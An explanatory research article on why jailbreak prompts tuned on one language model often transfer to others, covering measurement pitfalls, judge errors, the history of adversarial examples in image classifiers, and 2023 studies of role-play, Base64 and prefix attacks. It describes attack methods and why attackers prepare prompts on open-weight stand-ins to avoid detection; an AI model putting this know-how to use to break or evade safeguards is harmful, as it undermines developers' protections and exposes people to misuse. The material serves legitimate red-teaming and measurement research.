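# Cross-model transfer of jailbreak prompts: why an attack tuned on one model often works on others

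## What a jailbreak is and how its transfer is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks are role-play scenarios, some hide the request in a cipher or a rarely spoken language, and some are adversarial suffixes, which are strings that an automated search finds and appends to the request. A jailbreak that works on one company's model sometimes fails completely on a model that another company built separately, and sometimes works there word for word, which researchers call transfer. The source model is the one on which someone found or tuned the attack, and the target model is a different one on which they try it without further tuning.

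If jailbreaks often transfer between models, a weakness in one product is probably a weakness in its competitors' products too, and a developer cannot judge its own exposure by studying only its own system. The many published transfer rates are hard to compare because researchers differ in which attacks they count, how many tries they allow, and who or what decides that an attack has worked.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

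Pre-training adjusts a language model's parameters on very large amounts of text until the model assigns high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. This process does not specifically train the model to refuse harmful requests. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes its two main methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example dialogues, and preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable than the alternatives. Safety training uses the same methods to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

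Safety training makes a refusal by far the most likely continuation after a plainly harmful request, but the knowledge needed to answer mostly stays in the model's parameters. A jailbreak can therefore work by changing the input until a helpful continuation is again likely enough to appear.

Commercial services usually add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models or probes that check inputs, outputs or internal activations and can block a response. OpenAI protects GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, with trained refusals, safeguard classifiers and offline detection of misuse. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker has to get past every layer, so a prompt can transfer to the underlying model and still fail against the product.

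### Why prepare an attack on some other model

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Attackers can then run it on their own hardware and compute gradients to estimate how a small change to the input would alter the probability of a compliant answer. They can also run an automated search for as long as they like, unobserved. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, where users see little more than text and their failed attempts leave a record. OpenAI, for example, applies more conservative safeguards to accounts it assesses as higher risk.

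So an attacker has good reason to do the conspicuous part of the work on an open-weight stand-in and send the closed model only the finished prompt. The stand-in can be a capable model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The finished prompt may still fail, however. Angell and colleagues call transfer "highly inconsistent, unpredictable", especially against models with heavy safety training.

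### Same text, same technique, many requests

Transfer in the strict sense concerns a fixed text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its formal description of jailbreaking, in which a method uses a model to produce altered prompts. The attack is "direct" if the prompts are tested on that same model and a "transfer" attack if they are tested on a different one.

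A jailbreak technique can work on two models even if no single prompt works on both. In PAIR, a well-known automated attack, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target model complies. PAIR will usually produce different prompts for two different chatbots. A high success rate on both shows that the technique transfers, but it doesn't show whether either prompt would have worked on the other chatbot. This matters to developers because a filter that recognises one prompt may not stop a reworded version.

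Universality, a separate property from transfer, is the success of one attack across many harmful requests on the same model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) has both words in its title because a prompt can have either property without the other. A suffix might make one model answer a hundred harmful requests but fail on all of them with another model, while a story written around a single request might work on five models but be useless for any other request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of universality. The researchers, working at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an automated search against the company's safeguard classifiers and obtained 135 prefixes. Any prefix could go in front of any question, so they drew one at random for each question.

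### What a transfer rate counts

In a hypothetical test, a researcher tries 100 attacks on a source model, each with a different harmful request, and 60 succeed. The researcher then sends those 60 unchanged to a target model, where 24 succeed. The transfer rate can be reported as 24% of all the attacks or 40% of those that worked on the source. The 40% figure estimates how likely an attack that works on the source is to work on the target. The 24% figure measures the share of all attacks that work on both models, so it falls when the source is harder to break. If only 30 attacks had succeeded on the source and 40% of those had transferred, this figure would be 12%, even though the target was the same.

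The target may have answered some of the 24 successful requests even without the jailbreak. Suppose it answers 6 of the 60 requests without the jailbreak, and those 6 are among the 24 successes. Excluding them leaves 18 transfers out of the 54 requests that the target normally refuses, or 33%. Those 18 transfers are 18% of the original 100 attacks.

This correction can be large. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 "harmful" requests. With no jailbreak, 31% of the requests already counted as successes on Meta's Llama 2 7B and 52% on Vicuna 7B, both small open-weight models. Many of the requests were innocuous. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

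Suppose the invented researcher now tries ten different attacks on every request and counts a request as broken if any of them works on the target. If each attack has a 24% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, all ten fail with probability 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. The reported success rate rises from 24% to about 94%, even though no single attack has improved. Independence is a generous assumption, though. If all ten attacks broke the same 24 of 100 requests, the rate would stay at 24%. Real collections of requests fall somewhere between these two cases.

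If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so a small p does not protect a model for long. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. The International AI Safety Report found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. By the same formula, that would require a success rate of only about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

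Some published comparisons have counted success over many responses for one attack and over a single response for another. In a study by Huang and colleagues, one attack scored 89% on Llama 2 13B and a rival scored 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first had 392 responses per request and the second had one. They also sent Chu's plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes responses unusually random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu's comparison had reached 88%. Different judges produced the two figures, so the gap between them means little, but most of the other methods scored below 60% on that model.

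The measured success rate of an attack with adjustable settings also depends on how many settings are counted. Across two families of attack and three target models, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the best single setting had a success rate 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests that at least one setting broke. A transfer study that reports one setting can therefore get a very different result from one that pools them all, even for the same pair of models.

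### Who decides that an attack worked

All the figures so far depend on a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, to decide whether each attack succeeded. One such rule, refusal-phrase matching, counts a response as a jailbreak if it contains none of the stock phrases on a list, such as "I'm sorry". It is free to run and always gives the same verdict on the same response, and researchers still use it. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a list of 30 phrases as its main judge to about 215,000 responses and also reports results from a model judge. But phrase matching counts gibberish as a jailbreak if it contains none of the listed phrases.

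Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built the standard alternative. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that the major providers all forbid and whose answers a reader can check, together with a model judge that scores each response as

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 0 or 1. The other two scores, for how convincing and how detailed the response is, are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero overall. A response that complies and is rated 5 for convincingness and 3 for detail scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. A response that complies but is rated 1 on both, because it is nonsense, also scores zero.

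To test the judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses on the same scale. Phrase matching overrated the responses by an average of 0.484, nearly half the scale, while the StrongREJECT rubric was off by 0.012. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase matching's ranking of the jailbreak methods correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39, against +0.85 for the rubric), so a researcher who relied on it would tend to mistake weaker attacks for stronger ones. The UK government's library of AI evaluations now includes StrongREJECT.

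The choice of judge can make an attack appear to transfer when it doesn't. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 requests. One attack translated the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and the answer back into English. Phrase matching gave it success rates of 92%, 100% and 96%, which would suggest a flaw shared by all three models, but a model judge following StrongREJECT's instructions gave it 2%, 6% and 0%. When the researchers read the final Vicuna responses, they found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English. Nobody had separately validated the model judge for this task, but the researchers' reading leaves little doubt that its scores are closer to the truth.

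Model judges also make errors. On two of the models that *MultiBreak* (2026) examined, the success rates from two recent judges differed by about 30%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) checked its main judge against two human raters, who agreed with each other in 89.0% of cases on whether a response complied. On 97 responses with a human consensus, the judge made five errors, each time counting a safe response as a jailbreak.

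For transfer the most awkward errors are those that vary from model to model. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%. Those numbers follow if the judge recognises 90% of successes and passes 30% of failures on one model, and 76% and 16% on the other. A transfer study always compares responses from at least two models, so it is exposed to exactly this. The danger is real enough: according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the reliability of model judges worsens on responses to jailbreaks and on responses from different models.

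### When the answer is worse than it looks

A response can be on topic, detailed and wrong. Few judges know enough chemistry or biology to notice, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, replaced harmful questions with ones that have known answers. They took open-weight Llama 3.1 models, made them refuse mathematics or biology, jailbroke them with eight attacks and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost among the responses that get past the refusal:

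tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy.

The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems. Under PAIR, the tax (the share of that accuracy lost) reached 91%, which left an accuracy of about 8%. Giving the model many examples of compliant dialogue reduced its accuracy very little. Success rate and tax had no clear relation, so a table of success rates doesn't show which attacks yield usable help.

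Nikolić and colleagues also found that the jailbreak tax stayed about as high from 8 billion parameters to 405 billion. A year later, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic found that a stronger model lost less accuracy. Across 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The choice of attacks probably explains part of the disagreement. Nineteen of the 28 were ciphers, and the audit of transcripts showed that Opus 4.5 decoded some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Zhu's team also tried ten ways of posing each question and kept the best result. They tested one family of models on harmless multiple-choice questions, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

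Still, the newer result matters for transfer because it means the tax depends on the target model as well as the attack. A cipher prompt that produces garble on a small source model may produce a competent answer on a larger target, but a researcher who screened prompts only on the small model would discard it.

### Why one response is a weak test

Chat models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Angell and colleagues note that GPT-4 has given varying answers even at the setting that should remove the randomness. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again. Llama 2 7B refused all 50 plain requests when Nguyen and colleagues sent each one once. When they sent each request 100 times, with no jailbreak and at an ordinary default setting, their StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one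 success for half the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the share at 42%. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37%.

This affects a transfer test twice, once on each model. Suppose each attack in a set succeeds in 10% of responses on both the source and the target. A researcher who draws one response per model will keep the tenth of the attacks that happened to work on the source, try them on the target, and report a transfer rate of 10%, even though the two models behave identically. If the researcher drew ten responses per attack on each model and counted an attack as successful when at least one response succeeded, the rate would be 65%.

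Drawing more responses per prompt and keeping the best score makes it more likely that a judge's mistake will be counted as a success. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, it will find at least one "success" among 100 harmless responses 87% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that a model judge can also give the same response different verdicts on repeated calls, and it counts a jailbreak only when every call returns the verdict "harmful". Angell and colleagues draw ten responses per prompt and keep both the average and the best score, to distinguish an attack that works nearly every time from one that succeeded once by luck.

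## 2013 to 2022: transfer between image classifiers and its first explanations

Researchers first found transfer in image classifiers, about ten years before they reported it for chatbots. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel in an image and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. Transfer is easier to measure here than with jailbreaks because the classifiers in these studies always give the same image the same label, and researchers can check that label against the true one without having to choose a judge.

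### Separately trained networks make the same mistakes

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network mislabel it. They tested networks for photographs and smaller ones for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually one a person would hardly notice, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

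They then tested each digit network on the adversarial examples they had made for the others. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest rate involved two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights, and it occurred when examples made for the one with the stronger penalty were tested on the other. In the opposite direction the rate was 11.7%, barely above the 10% of unaltered images that the classifier with the stronger penalty already got wrong. The size of the changes probably explains part of this asymmetry. The classifier with the stronger penalty was harder to fool, so the examples made for it were altered more (by 0.1 on average, against 0.062, where 1 is the full range from black to white).

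The two classifiers may have shared mistakes because they had learned from the same images. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 images of digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled networks trained on the other 5.1% to 8.2% of the time, while random noise of about the same size caused errors 2% to 3% of the time. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the rates rose to between 22% and 50%, while the error rate from noise of that size stayed under 3%. The shared mistakes therefore can't come only from the particular images in one training set.

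### The linear explanation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too close to linear. An early guess had been that the networks are extremely non-linear and that adversarial examples sit in tiny scattered pockets. They objected that this does not explain why two networks would have the same pockets.

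The argument is exact for a linear classifier with two labels. Such a classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and chooses one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Let a be the list of weights of the source model A, b the weights of the target model B, and x the image. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most e, and wants to raise A's score as far as possible, should raise every pixel with a positive weight by e and lower every pixel with a negative weight by e. The altered image is x + e·sign(a), where sign(a) is a list of +1s and −1s. A's score changes by

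a·(x + e·sign(a)) − a·x = e × (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|).

If B receives the same altered image, its score changes by

b·(x + e·sign(a)) − b·x = e × (b·sign(a)).

The change to each pixel moves B's score in the direction the attacker wants if A's and B's weights for that pixel have the same sign, and in the opposite direction if the signs differ.

Suppose three pixels have weights a = (2, −1, 3), so that sign(a) = (1, −1, 1), and the step is e = 0.1. A's score rises by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.6. If it started at −0.4, it is now 0.2 and the label flips. Suppose B also starts at −0.4.

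- If B has similar weights, (1.5, −1.2, 2.5), its score rises by 0.1 × (1.5 + 1.2 + 2.5) = 0.52, to 0.12, and the attack transfers.
- If B has dissimilar weights, (2, 3, 0.5), its score changes by 0.1 × (2 − 3 + 0.5) = −0.05, to −0.45, and the attack fails.

The dissimilar model can still be attacked directly. An attacker who knew its weights would raise all three pixels and add 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55 to its score, which is enough to flip the label. Two models can therefore both be easy to attack directly even when an attack tuned on one fails on the other.

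Real images have many more than three pixels. If the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixels, A's score changes by e × m × n, so a step too small to see can have a large effect when hundreds of pixels all move the score in the same direction. Random noise has much less effect because the changes it makes to the score mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, in a direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%.

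Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their designers keep them nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. For a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. It measures how a small change in each pixel would change the network's error. Moving every pixel one step in the direction of its gradient's sign made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

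On this account, transfer happens because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so they should also agree on which wrong label to give. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, a strongly non-linear model that is confident only near particular points. When the linear classifier and the deep network both got an image wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier agreed more often, as the account predicts. But 54.3% is a lot of agreement for a model chosen for its non-linearity, and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes.

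### Substitute models

Transfer became a practical security problem in 2016, when Papernot, Jha and colleagues attacked classifiers whose parameters they couldn't see (*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*). They sent images to the target, recorded the labels it returned, and trained their own network to give the same labels. They then made adversarial examples on this substitute model and sent them to the target.

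They attacked digit classifiers that they had created in their own accounts on commercial services. MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the altered digits, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%, with only 800 queries each to Amazon and Google. The changes were fairly large, up to 0.3 of the brightness range per pixel, and Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, the same simple type as the substitute. Even a substitute that began from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, and got only 67% of ordinary test images right, produced examples that fooled MetaMind's model 78.72% of the time.

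These rates show that hiding a model's parameters gives limited protection. They don't show how often two independently built models share a weakness, because a substitute has learned from the target's own answers, as in distillation. Papernot and colleagues also found that a defence can look better than it is if developers test it only with direct attacks. After they trained one network on adversarial examples with small changes, a direct attack fooled it 10.12% of the time and an attack from a substitute 38.54%. Such training can flatten the defended model's gradients, which a direct attack uses, without moving the boundary between its labels very far. An attacker can still use the substitute's gradients. Training on larger changes reduced the rates to 0.91% for the direct attack and 1.31% for the transferred one.

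Transfer also depends on the kind of target model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared five kinds of digit classifier. The deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the adversarial examples, depending on which model they were made on. The range for the decision tree, which classifies through a series of simple tests on the pixels, was 47.20% to 89.29%. Some of the spread within each range is due to differences in attack strength, because the attacks made on the decision tree changed the images far less than the others did. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) put the general range of transfer rates at "a few percent to almost 100%", depending on the source model, the target model and the data.

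### Any error or a chosen error

Digits are small and simple, so it was unclear whether networks for ordinary photographs would behave the same way. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) on five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, and separated attacks meant to produce any wrong label from attacks meant to produce a specific one.

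| Attack | Typical change per pixel (scale of 0 to 255) | Success on source | Success on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, small change | 1.2 to 1.6 | 100% | 0 to 16% |
| Any wrong label, larger change | 22.5 to 23.8 | 100% | 61 to 95% |
| Chosen wrong label | 22.9 to 23.6 | 100% | 0 to 4% |
| Chosen wrong label, four sources at once | 29.7 to 31.1 | 63 to 99% | 11 to 46% |

A large enough change to a photograph usually fooled the other networks, but they almost never gave the label the attacker had chosen. Liu and colleagues suspected that an image that fools several networks at once depends less on the quirks of any one. They therefore made images against four networks together and tested them on the fifth, which raised the rate at which it gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46%. The larger size of these changes can't explain the increase, since equally large changes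 made against a single network produced the chosen label at most 5% of the time.

They also sent images to Clarifai, a commercial service with its own training data and its own list of labels. Of the images made on one network to get a chosen label, 57% led Clarifai to return irrelevant labels, but only 2% produced something close to the chosen label. For images made on several networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged these matches themselves, by eye.

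A jailbreak resembles an attack that aims for a chosen label more than one that aims for any wrong label, because the attacker wants the model to answer a particular request, not just produce unusual output. The comparison is loose because many different responses would count as an answer, while only one label counts as a match.

Liu and colleagues' measurements also counted against the linear explanation. They measured the angle between the gradients of each pair of networks and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 means the gradients point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. If the networks were linear, the effect of a step along network A's gradient on network B's error would equal the cosine times the effect of an equally long step along B's own gradient. With a cosine of 0.02, it would be a fiftieth as large. Yet a large step along one network's gradient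 left the others correct on only 7% to 25% of photographs, compared with 67% to 86% for random noise of similar size. Much of the transfer between networks of this size must therefore come from something other than matching weights.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly by calculating exactly where a network's response bends along a straight line away from an image. The response bends more often along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation that needs the response to be nearly straight there.

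### Shared regions and nearby boundaries

Liu and colleagues noticed that the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where the predicted label changes, lay close together even though the gradients did not match. For the one photograph they plotted in detail, one network had a small region of wrong labels that the others lacked. An attack that makes the smallest possible change may end in such a region and fail on the other networks, while a larger change crosses every network's boundary.

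*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how large the shared region is. Suppose an attack can fool the model with only a fraction α of the effect of a step along the gradient. The squared alignments of mutually perpendicular directions with the gradient add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² such directions can each have that much effect. If a fifth of the effect is enough, there can be 25 of them. The more of these directions two models each have, the more likely they are to share some.

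For two simple digit networks, an average of about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the source, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the 44 fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the kind normally used for images, about 15 directions fooled the source and about 2 of those also fooled the target, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

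They also measured how far the boundaries were from the original image in the direction of an attack. One undefended network's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the gap between it and a similar network's boundary was only 0.32. Training the second network on adversarial examples increased the gap to 0.63. Even then, crossing both boundaries takes a change of only about 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27, so an attack of size 5 easily crosses both. This also explains why Szegedy's and Liu's larger changes transferred much better than their smallest ones.

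Two models can be accurate on the same task and both be fragile without sharing attacks, so vulnerability alone does not explain transfer. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a modified version of the digit data, on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. As in the three-weight case with dissimilar models, each model can have its own weakness.

### Aligned gradients and steep targets

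*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), by Demontis and colleagues, brought two of these ideas together. For a small step of length e along A's gradient, B's error rises by approximately

e × (size of B's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients).

The cosine is the gradient alignment between the two models, while the size of the gradient depends only on the target. More complex targets tend to have larger gradients. A model free to fit its training data very closely tends to respond more steeply to small changes in the input. A target can therefore be vulnerable to transferred attacks because it resembles the source or because it is fragile in general. Researchers who later tried to predict jailbreak transfer from similarity between models' internal representations had to separate these two causes.

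Papernot's team had already found some evidence for alignment in their study of substitutes. The gradient signs of substitute and target agreed far more often than chance would predict, mainly on the central pixels where the digits are, and attacks from substitutes with less agreement transferred less well. But each substitute had learned to copy its target, which presumably made their gradients more alike. Liu's photograph networks had not learned to copy each other, and their gradients were nearly perpendicular. The formula also holds only for small steps, and Liu's successful attacks used larger ones. Alignment looks more useful for ranking pairs of models than for explaining all the transfer between them.

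### Fragile features that really do predict the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas and colleagues, proposed an explanation, based on the data, for why separately trained networks come to have aligned gradients and nearby boundaries. An image of a cat contains the cat's shape, but it may also contain faint patterns that are correlated with cats in photographs and that a tiny change can reverse. The paper calls these non-robust features. They predict the label accurately on ordinary images, so training encourages networks to use them, and networks trained on different samples of similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses such a feature then fools every network that relies on it.

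To test this, the researchers slightly altered images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the wrong class. A dog that the network now classified as a cat, for example, was labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to people, and only the non-robust features matched them in a way that would be useful on normal photographs. New networks trained on these images still classified normal photographs well above chance. The types of network that learned most from the altered images were also the ones most often fooled by the original network's adversarial examples, as the explanation predicts.

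Attacks probably transfer through robust features as well as fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples transferred better when they were made on networks trained to resist small changes than when they were made on ordinary networks. A resistant network relies more on robust features, which survive small changes, so an attack on it has to alter them. The result suggests that networks share robust features even more widely than fragile ones, although this transfer advantage shrank when training made the source network very resistant.

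A more recent experiment also suggests that what models learn from common data helps explain transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared ordinary attacks on an image's pixels with attacks that directly altered a network's internal activations. The pixel attacks transferred between classifiers, but the activation attacks showed little or no sign of transfer. Two networks receive the same pixels, but each develops its own internal coordinates, so a direction that represents "cat" in one may not represent anything in the other.

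### Trigger phrases reach language models

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, brought this kind of attack to language models. They searched for short sequences of tokens that would push a model towards a particular output when added to any input from a dataset. In one dataset, SNLI, a model reads pairs of sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, triggers cut a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. In a reading test, a trigger made a model answer 72% of "why" questions with the same violent phrase. Another made GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, write racist passages after openings that had nothing to do with race.

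Wallace and colleagues needed access to one model's internals to find each trigger, but the triggers transferred to other models on every task they considered. They also found that the SNLI triggers exploited biases in the dataset, accidental patterns that let a model guess the answer without comparing the sentences. This finding fits the features explanation well, since any model that learns from SNLI can pick up the same patterns.

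It was still uncertain how far the image results would carry over to text. The linear argument depends on tiny changes to hundreds of pixels, but a token can't change by a tiny amount. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient estimates the effect of changing those numbers slightly. An attacker has to swap in another token, whose numbers may be too far from the original's for the estimate to hold. A second model also uses different numbers for the same token and may split the text into tokens differently. However, each position in a trigger can hold any of thousands of tokens, so even a short trigger gives an attacker many options.

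Nor can an attacker make a text attack slightly stronger to carry it past a second model's boundary, which is what helped so much with images. Tramèr and colleagues met a version of this problem when they studied malware detectors whose inputs are yes-or-no features. To measure the distance between two boundaries they had to allow values between yes and no, because whole steps were too coarse. (Smooth inputs are no guarantee of transfer either: image attacks on models that take both pictures and text later often failed on other such models.)

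Text attacks are also easier to spot than image attacks. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives "zoning tapping fiennes" as an example from the 2019 work and notes that simple checks can detect such ungrammatical strings, whereas an altered photograph may look normal.

The models Wallace's team attacked were also easier targets in one respect. Nobody had trained GPT-2 to refuse harmful requests, so a trigger only had to steer it towards text it could already produce. An attack on a later chatbot would also have to overcome its refusals, which each developer trained separately with its own examples and rules.

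## 2023: the same prompts work on several chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, in November 2022. Users soon found ways around its refusals and posted the prompts that worked. During 2023, researchers tried such prompts on other companies' chatbots and began to generate new ones automatically. The developers have since retired the closed models in these tests, so the success rates are historical and don't estimate how current products would respond.

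### Role-play prompts shared online

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks that 803 user accounts had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-collecting websites over about a year. The most widespread family was DAN, short for "do anything now", which tells the chatbot to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The writers mostly wrote for ChatGPT. On FlowGPT, a website that asks users which model a prompt is for, about 93% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

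To see whether the prompts worked elsewhere, the researchers took 55 of them from the 11 largest families and combined each with 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They sent every combination five times to six models. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question.

| Model (developer) | All questions: no jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt | Illegal activity: no jailbreak | Average prompt | Best prompt |
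|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41% | 69% | 100% | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44% | 69% | 100% | 1% | 54% | 100% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 53% | 56% | 91% | 13% | 49% | 85% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 60% | 68% | 97% | 11% | 47% | 97% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 48% | 66% | 95% | 7% | 53% | 90% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 86% | 87% | 94% | 77% | 77% | 89% |

The results for all questions understate how well the prompts worked, because the models answered many of the questions without a jailbreak. GPT-3.5, for example, answered 97% of those about political lobbying without one. On PaLM 2, the average prompt raised the success rate by less than three percentage points. The questions about illegal activity are a better test, since every model except Dolly normally refused most of them. On those five models, the average prompt succeeded between 47% and 54% of the time, even though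 they came from four different developers.

Models can have similar average success rates even if different prompts worked on each, and the best prompt may also differ between models. Shen and colleagues do report that five prompts each succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those two models came from the same company.

### Faults that similar training would produce

To explain why chatbots would share such weaknesses, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways.

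They called the first "competing objectives". A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two aims conflict with the third. Suppose a company trains an assistant never to reveal the endings of detective novels, and a reader asks it for a review that opens with the words "The murderer turns out to be". Opening with a requested phrase is ordinary instruction-following, which the company has rewarded thousands of times. After those words, a name is a far more likely continuation than a refusal, because that is how such sentences continue in the text the model learned from.

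The second, mismatched generalisation, arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of input than safety training does. If the reader asks for the ending in Morse code, the assistant may understand the request because it learned Morse code from the web. But the company's examples of refusals were all in ordinary English, so the assistant never learned to refuse a request in this form.

Another company's assistant would probably give away the ending in both cases too, even if the two companies had never shared data or code. They would only need to have pre-trained their models on web text, rewarded instruction-following, and then added a much smaller set of refusals.

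Wei and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using about 30 kinds of prompt and 32 harmful requests, and labelled the responses by hand. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt told it to start with an agreeable opening, but with only 6% when the opening was just "Hello!". This supports the idea of competing objectives, because the wording should matter if the opening works by making a refusal unlikely to follow. Claude, however, complied with none of the requests in either case.

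Success rates for the popular role-play prompts differed even more between companies. One of these prompts succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 and 75% with GPT-4, but on none with Claude. On a further 317 requests, it succeeded on 86% with GPT-4 and none with Claude. Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused even a harmless question when it was placed inside one of these prompts, so it was probably reacting to the role play rather than the request.

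Requests written in Base64, a standard way of turning data into plain characters, succeeded at similar rates on GPT-4 (34%) and Claude (38%). On GPT-3.5 the rate was only 3%, mostly because the model couldn't follow instructions in Base64. A weaker model can therefore be safe from an attack simply because it doesn't understand the request. Combining several techniques worked best on the two stronger models, with success rates of up to 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude.

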